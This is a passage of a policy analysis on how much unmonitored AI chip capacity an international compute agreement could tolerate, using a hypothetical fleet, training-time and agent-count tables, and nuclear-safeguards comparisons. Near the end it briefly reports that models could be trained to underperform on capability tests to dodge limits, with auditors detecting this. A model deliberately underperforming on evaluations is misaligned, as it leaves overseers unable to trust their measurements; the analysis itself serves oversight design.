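The hypothetical fleet has 10 million H100-equivalents. An accounting error of 6% at the 20 largest providers could hide 480,000 of them. If the eight mid-sized hosts with false declarations are of average size (3,750 H100-equivalents each) and hide half of their chips, that adds 15,000. The exempt operators hold another 500,000.

| Where the capacity is | H100-equivalents | Who holds it |
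|---|---|---|
| Accounting error at the largest providers | 480,000 | 20 companies, averaging 24,000 each |
| False declarations | 15,000 | 8 mid-sized hosts |
| Operators below the line of 500 | 500,000 | thousands of small operators |
| Total | 995,000 | |

The total is about 10% of the fleet, and the mid-sized hosts contribute almost none of it. After a year of imperfect inspections that found no cheating, about 26 is the most that could plausibly be cheating in this way, and together they would hide fewer than 50,000. Extra inspectors for this tier would do little to reduce the total, although they might catch a single host with a large hidden block.

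The sum leaves out hosts that should have registered but never did. Based on the invented chip balance, these hosts may have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and including them would bring the remainder to about 1.2 million.

An unmonitored remainder of a million H100-equivalents is as large as a leading AI company's fleet was recently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. According to the same article, a company with 1 million could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. But OpenAI could direct its whole fleet, while the hypothetical remainder has thousands of owners.

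### If the limit is a cap on AI research

Suppose the parties agree to use no more than 2 million H100-equivalents for AI research, a fifth of the hypothetical fleet. If all the unmonitored capacity secretly went to research, the total would exceed the cap by 50%. If a tenth of it did, the total would exceed the cap by 5%.

The first case would require twenty competing companies and thousands of small operators to cheat at once. The second is much easier to imagine, because four large providers could supply almost all of the capacity by cheating as much as the auditors' margin of error allows, and they already have the models and the researchers. To get as much from exempt operators, someone would have to rent about 200 hosts just below the exemption threshold.

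#### What the extra chips would add to research

Exceeding a cap on chips by 5% may speed up research by less than 5%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development between two rival powers, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed. On that assumption, exceeding the cap by 50% would speed up research by about 22%, and exceeding it by 5% would speed it up by about 2.5%.

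Diminishing returns make a separate secret project more worrying, however. A project with a twentieth of the permitted compute would run at about 22% of the permitted speed, and one with half the compute at about 71%. Small hidden projects would get more done per chip than the permitted projects and could also copy from them. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Gan derived that share from the model's other assumptions and did not measure it.

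#### How many agents the remainder could run

If the worry is the number of AI agents doing research, the basic formula is:

agents = diverted capacity ÷ capacity per agent

Capacity per agent is hard to estimate. The most careful public attempt is *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), which estimates how many human workers OpenAI's systems could match on tasks they can already do. The company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, coincidentally the same as the accounting error in the invented fleet. The paper uses this hardware figure and usage data to estimate that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day.

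Work published by Epoch AI estimates how many human workers GPT-5 equals by working out how many tokens match a day of human work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 7 million, or about 15 workers for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI describes the work as speculative and gives a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million.

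Two less formal estimates are lower. The newsletter writer caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks that models can already solve. A chip running around the clock would then match six people working eight-hour days. 01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that all the computing power in the world in early 2026 could support 6.8 million AI workers. It assumes that each one writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week and that half the capacity is left idle to handle peaks in demand. Epoch AI has counted roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so this is about one worker for every three H100-equivalents.

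| Workers per H100-equivalent | If the whole remainder is diverted | If a tenth is diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14.5 million | 1.45 million |
| 6 | 6 million | 600,000 |
| about ⅓ | 335,000 | 33,500 |

The estimates in the table differ more than fortyfold, but even the smallest is over three times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI believes the leading AI companies employ. The comparison covers only the tasks today's agents can do, which isn't everything a researcher does, so a tenth of the remainder couldn't necessarily replace those companies' staff.

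Uncertainty about how many agents a chip can run matters less if the parties measure a violation relative to the cap. A hidden chip runs about as many agents as a permitted one, so diverting a tenth of the unmonitored remainder adds 5% to the permitted workforce whichever estimate is right. Negotiators need the absolute number only if they believe research becomes dangerous above some fixed number of agents, and nobody has shown what that number would be.

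#### Tight caps leave less room

The amount of unmonitored capacity an agreement can tolerate depends heavily on how strict its cap is. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft proposals for American regulation from the AI Futures Project, suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. That would leave only 5% for making models more capable. If a company used another 6% for that work undetected, its total would be more than double the permitted amount.

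The proposal already allows for a leak of about that size. In modelling its effects, the group assumes that insights from the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The group would also start with a safety share of only 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the share once the checks had been shown to work. Negotiators could treat the exempt tier the same way, starting with a low threshold on the assumption that small operators will divert all their capacity, and raising it only as evidence of honest use comes in.

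### If the limit protects a training ban

An inference agreement may exist partly to stop developers from training models under cover of serving customers. The question then is how long a forbidden run would take on the diverted chips:

time = operations in the run ÷ (chips × operations per chip per second)

The table uses the MIRI drafters' working figure of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100. It applies that speed to one exempt host, the average large provider's accounting error, and the whole remainder.

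| Training run (operations) | 500 chips | 24,000 chips | 995,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 23 days | 12 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 231 days | 5 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 6 years | 48 days | 28 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 32 years | 8 months | 6 days |

Nobody could achieve the times in the last column, because the chips belong to thousands of owners and training across scattered sites wastes much of the computing power. For ordinary training, the largest block of chips one actor can gather matters more than the total.

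Turning the formula round gives the largest block an agreement can leave unwatched:

tolerable block = operations in the run ÷ (operations per chip per second × time to detection)

If inspectors would notice a forbidden run within 90 days, they could tolerate 129 chips in one place under a ban that starts at 10²⁴ operations, about 1,300 under a ban that starts at 10²⁵, and about 13,000 under one that starts at 10²⁶. The hypothetical exemption threshold of 500 chips is low enough for the last two bans but much too high for the first. Exempt hosts file no reports, so detection would probably take longer than 90 days. If it took a full year, the number of chips tolerable in one place under the strictest ban would fall to 32.

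A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations is strict by the standards of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. At the speed in the table, one exempt host with 500 chips could do the first amount of training in three months and the second in under four. The drafters chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they judged that setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

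Reinforcement learning weakens the rule about the largest block. The developer has to adjust the weights in one place, but the model's attempts at a task can run anywhere. A developer could rent exempt hosts to generate the attempts and send only the results to a central cluster. For this kind of training, the parties would have to consider the total exempt capacity that one customer can rent.

### If the limit is meant to stop dangerous use

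Small operators can run very large models. Sixteen H100s can hold a model with a trillion weights, so an exempt host with 500 H100s could run about 31 copies. Such a host is limited by access to the weights, which it can get only if a developer has published them or someone has stolen them.

The gap between American and Chinese companies roughly indicates how far openly available models trail the frontier, since leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. ChinaTalk estimated six to seven months. Small operators can therefore probably run models close to the best that American companies had about six months earlier. The lag could be longer if Chinese companies withhold their strongest models, or shorter if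 an American company publishes the weights of a model near the frontier.

For a rule about which models a host may run, the lag between a model's release and its use matters more than the number of exempt chips. AI Futures Project suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A small host exempt from monitoring could download a newly published model and use it for this the same day, and no auditor would notice.

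#### What ten old chips can do

For some kinds of harm, the tolerable capacity is close to zero. Puri (2026, *Small models, big threats*, a RAND paper) estimated the computing needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images. He based each campaign on a real case, such as the automated accounts that spread disinformation about Brexit, and broke it down into the texts, images and recordings an attacker would have to generate. He then measured the computing needed to generate each item on an NVIDIA V100, a chip from 2017, using models with fewer than 30 billion weights.

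Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign. They cost a few thousand dollars second-hand and equal little more than one H100. That puts them below any threshold negotiators have discussed, including the 16 H100-equivalents in the MIRI draft. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns, but expects that they will soon be able to if they can't already.

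A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a limit low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop ordinary work. Puri also measured protein-structure prediction, call transcription, spam detection and the training of product-recommendation systems, among other ordinary tasks, and found that each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns.

National police already deal with these crimes, and an international cap on inference can be worth having without preventing them. The harder case is a frontier model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Baker and colleagues accept that a frontier model may be dangerous even when a host runs it only on a small scale.

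#### Replies to the worry about small deployments

An agreement could control the model's weights instead of the small operators' chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could encrypt a dangerous model so that only chips with built-in security features could decrypt it, and inspectors could then confirm that they knew of every use. An exempt host with 500 chips might then have no dangerous model to run on them. The technology isn't ready, and encryption offers no protection once a developer has published the weights or a thief has copied an unencrypted version.

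Another reply is that monitoring only has to delay the spread of new capabilities, since Baker and colleagues expect them to spread eventually and want governments to use the delay to prepare defences. But if the delay is only half a year, governments would have very little time to prepare for something like an engineered virus. Baker and colleagues mention that limiting the making and buying of chips, and perhaps the largest experiments on new algorithms, could extend the delay, though this would be costly.

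*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that cheaper AI lets more people train a model of a given standard but also improves everyone's models, so those with the most compute may stay ahead. Dangerous capabilities would then tend to appear first at the large providers, which is somewhat reassuring because inspectors watch them most closely. This argument supports the tiered design as a warning system. It is a weaker defence of the exemption, because small operators can cause harm once they reach a dangerous level, even if the large companies have moved well past it.

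### How the tolerable amount shrinks

A tolerance that is right at signing will be too generous a year later. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls threefold each year. At that rate, 500 chips could do after one year what 1,500 could do at signing. To allow no more training than at signing, the parties would have to cut a 500-chip tolerance to about 170 chips after one year, 55 after two, and fewer than 20 after three.

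By one measure, the compute needed to run models has fallen even faster. Puri compared the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six standard tests and found that the model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. If the compute needed to run agents fell as much, the 500,000 exempt H100-equivalents could run as many agents as 5 million, or half the hypothetical fleet, could a year earlier.

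That trend may not continue or apply to agents. The best score on the leaderboard was only 52%, so the data describe fairly weak models. Developers may also have tuned some of them to do well on the tests, as Puri acknowledges. Still, the direction isn't in much doubt. Scher and Thiergart also expect dangerous training to need less and less computing, and they think substantial danger will probably come from how people use and refine models after the initial training.

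Limits on hardware alone could make the problem worse. Lifland warns that delaying training runs without slowing research on algorithms would create a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements. If those improvements leaked, every unmonitored chip would become more useful. Unlike a ban on large training runs, a cap on research compute would reduce this risk.

#### The shrinking time to respond

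The amount of unmonitored capacity an agreement can tolerate also depends on how much time the other side has to react. In Gan's model, one country is six months behind the leader when both pause. If the follower then restarts in secret, it needs 12 months to catch up, because its progress slows as it runs out of the leader's ideas to copy. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months if it restarted after 12 months of compliance, and 5.7 months if it restarted after 24.

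Gan then asks how quickly monitoring must detect a secret restart. With the example's payoffs, detecting one in three before the follower catches up is enough to make cheating unprofitable, because a country that gets caught returns to an expensive and dangerous race. But two-thirds of attempts would still succeed, so a government that would accept no more than a 10% chance of success needs much faster detection. The table shows the average detection time under each standard, calculated from Gan's formulas.

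| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time to a finding that makes cheating unprofitable | Average time to a finding that holds success to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 5.2 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 3.7 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 2.5 months |

The stricter standard would cost more than three times as much as either country in the example would pay at the start of the pause. Even the looser standard becomes unaffordable after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to nearly 32 months, but if the cost doubled, the countries would never reach an agreement. If the follower started with as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and making cheating unprofitable would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

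These numbers come from assumptions about what each country values, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The model also treats being overtaken, even briefly, as a serious loss, though in one scenario the leader waits out the full 36 months, falls behind, and still reaches the most advanced AI first after restarting. More generally, Gan finds that a fixed standard for detection will fail. A monitoring system that finds a secret project within ten months looks adequate when the follower needs a year to catch up, but after 12 months of the pause it would find the project too late.

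### What nuclear inspectors tolerate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has worked with explicit tolerances for decades. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. The figures allow for material lost in manufacturing.

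The IAEA also traditionally sets a deadline for each kind of material. It aims to detect the diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. The deadlines are longer for materials that would take a bomb-maker longer to process.

An agreement on AI compute could define a significant quantity in the same way, using the formulas for training runs and agents. Deadlines for detection would be harder to set. Inspectors have days or months to find a secret training run, but chips that run models need no processing before someone can misuse them. Late detection may be bearable if the aim is to limit research, since the harm is roughly the work the agents did in the meantime. But no inspection could be quick enough to stop someone from asking a model how to make a pathogen.

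#### A national ceiling on exemptions

The IAEA also exempts small holdings, but more cautiously than the tiered design would. A country can ask it to exempt up to 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, with the weight of uranium adjusted for its enrichment. If all of it is plutonium, that is an eighth of a significant quantity. The limit applies to the whole country, however many laboratories share it.

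The tiered design limits the exempt capacity of each host but not of each country, so the exempt total grows with every new small operator. A national ceiling on exempt capacity would be a useful addition. If a country exceeded it, its government would have to lower the exemption threshold or move some chips into monitored buildings. Splitting a large host into smaller exempt ones would use up the country's allowance, so its government would have a reason to prevent such splits.

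The nuclear ratio would be very strict for AI chips. If negotiators treated 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the invented research cap, as a significant quantity, the ratio would allow each country an eighth of that, or 12,500. The 500,000 exempt H100-equivalents would fit under that limit only if 40 countries shared them equally, and the United States and China would almost certainly hold far more than their share. Hospitals and universities have many more uses for chips than for plutonium, so there is a good case for a higher ceiling, but it should still apply to each country as a whole.

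#### Errors larger than a bomb

Nuclear inspectors also face accounting errors. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Measurements that imprecise can't rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, so the IAEA adds cameras, seals and frequent stocktakes at such plants. Baker and colleagues note that when a facility's accounts are ambiguous, a common response is to measure everything in it again, which is slow and expensive.

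The largest AI providers are in a similar position. The average provider's error of 24,000 H100-equivalents is enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in half a day. The nuclear experience suggests that the parties shouldn't wait for perfect accounts. They could accept the error and use other evidence, such as staff interviews and sensors on the power supply, to make it hard to exploit.

### Three inspections or seven

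Technical standards can inform how much unmonitored capacity an agreement tolerates, but governments still have to choose the amount. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. As War on the Rocks recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven.

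War on the Rocks describes both figures, three visits and seven, as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, made in the knowledge that inspections also created opportunities for spying. Neither number came from seismology. If instruments could not identify the cause of 100 tremors in a year, and one was a bomb, three random visits would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven would have a 7% chance. Better information about where to look would improve both odds, but it is hard to see a technical standard that seven visits would meet and three would fail.

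The two sides never settled on a number. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, and both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years. Similarly, if an inference agreement exempts small operators from monitoring, work that the rules forbid at large providers will tend to move to the small ones.

Negotiators on AI would face the same trade-off between assurance and secrecy. War on the Rocks points out that even summary reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing is and how fast it could mobilise. Better analysis would help inspectors detect cheating, but it would also help a rival learn these secrets. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use any remaining doubt about compliance to demand more access.

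The agreement's purpose also affects the politics. War on the Rocks considers a more modest bargain, in which the two countries would declare their large training runs in advance without limiting them. A country that missed one of its rival's runs would lose some warning, but it would not have given up any research of its own. Governments could probably tolerate more unmonitored capacity under this deal than under a cap, because a country that obeys a cap while its rival cheats falls further behind.

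### When to review the thresholds

A line that nobody revises gets looser as chips and algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, with regular reassessment, wherever negotiators can't target harmful activity precisely. The formula for the tolerable block suggests a simple rule for updating the line:

new line = old line × (operations the run needs now ÷ operations it needed when the parties set the line)

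If a forbidden capability takes a third as much computing as it did a year ago, the threshold falls by two-thirds. The parties would also lower it if detection proved slower than they had assumed. Regular reviews should be frequent, perhaps every six months, because the world's stock of chips is growing several-fold a year.

The parties should review the capacity threshold before the next scheduled date if an open-weight model is released that tests show to have dangerous capabilities, because every exempt host could run such a model. Lowering the threshold would help only where harm depends on scale. For other dangers, the parties would have to restrict the model itself, which is difficult once people have copied it. They should also review the threshold early if the chip balance shows a larger gap than they agreed to tolerate, or if many hosts appear just below it.

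The AI Futures Project would adjust its limits using regular measurements of what AI companies' internal models can do. The advantage is that the limits would respond directly to capability, but companies could train their models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and having other AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Auditors would need access to the companies' internal models, which the largest providers might have to grant. Small operators would mostly run published models, which auditors could test without asking the operators.

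Reviews can tighten exemptions as well as limits. For decades the IAEA suspended most of its checks in countries with very little nuclear material. In 2005 its governing board decided that this was a weakness and revised the standard terms to require these countries to report what they hold and admit inspectors. The new terms applied to each country only once it agreed to them. An inference agreement could avoid that delay if its members agreed in advance to be bound by revised thresholds.

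The parties should also be able to raise the line, or inspectors would waste time on ordinary computers. A government might be willing to exempt more capacity once it had defences against a particular threat, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Because the parties may fail to agree on a new number, as they did in 1963, the treaty could provide for the line to fall automatically at each review unless they agree to keep or raise it.
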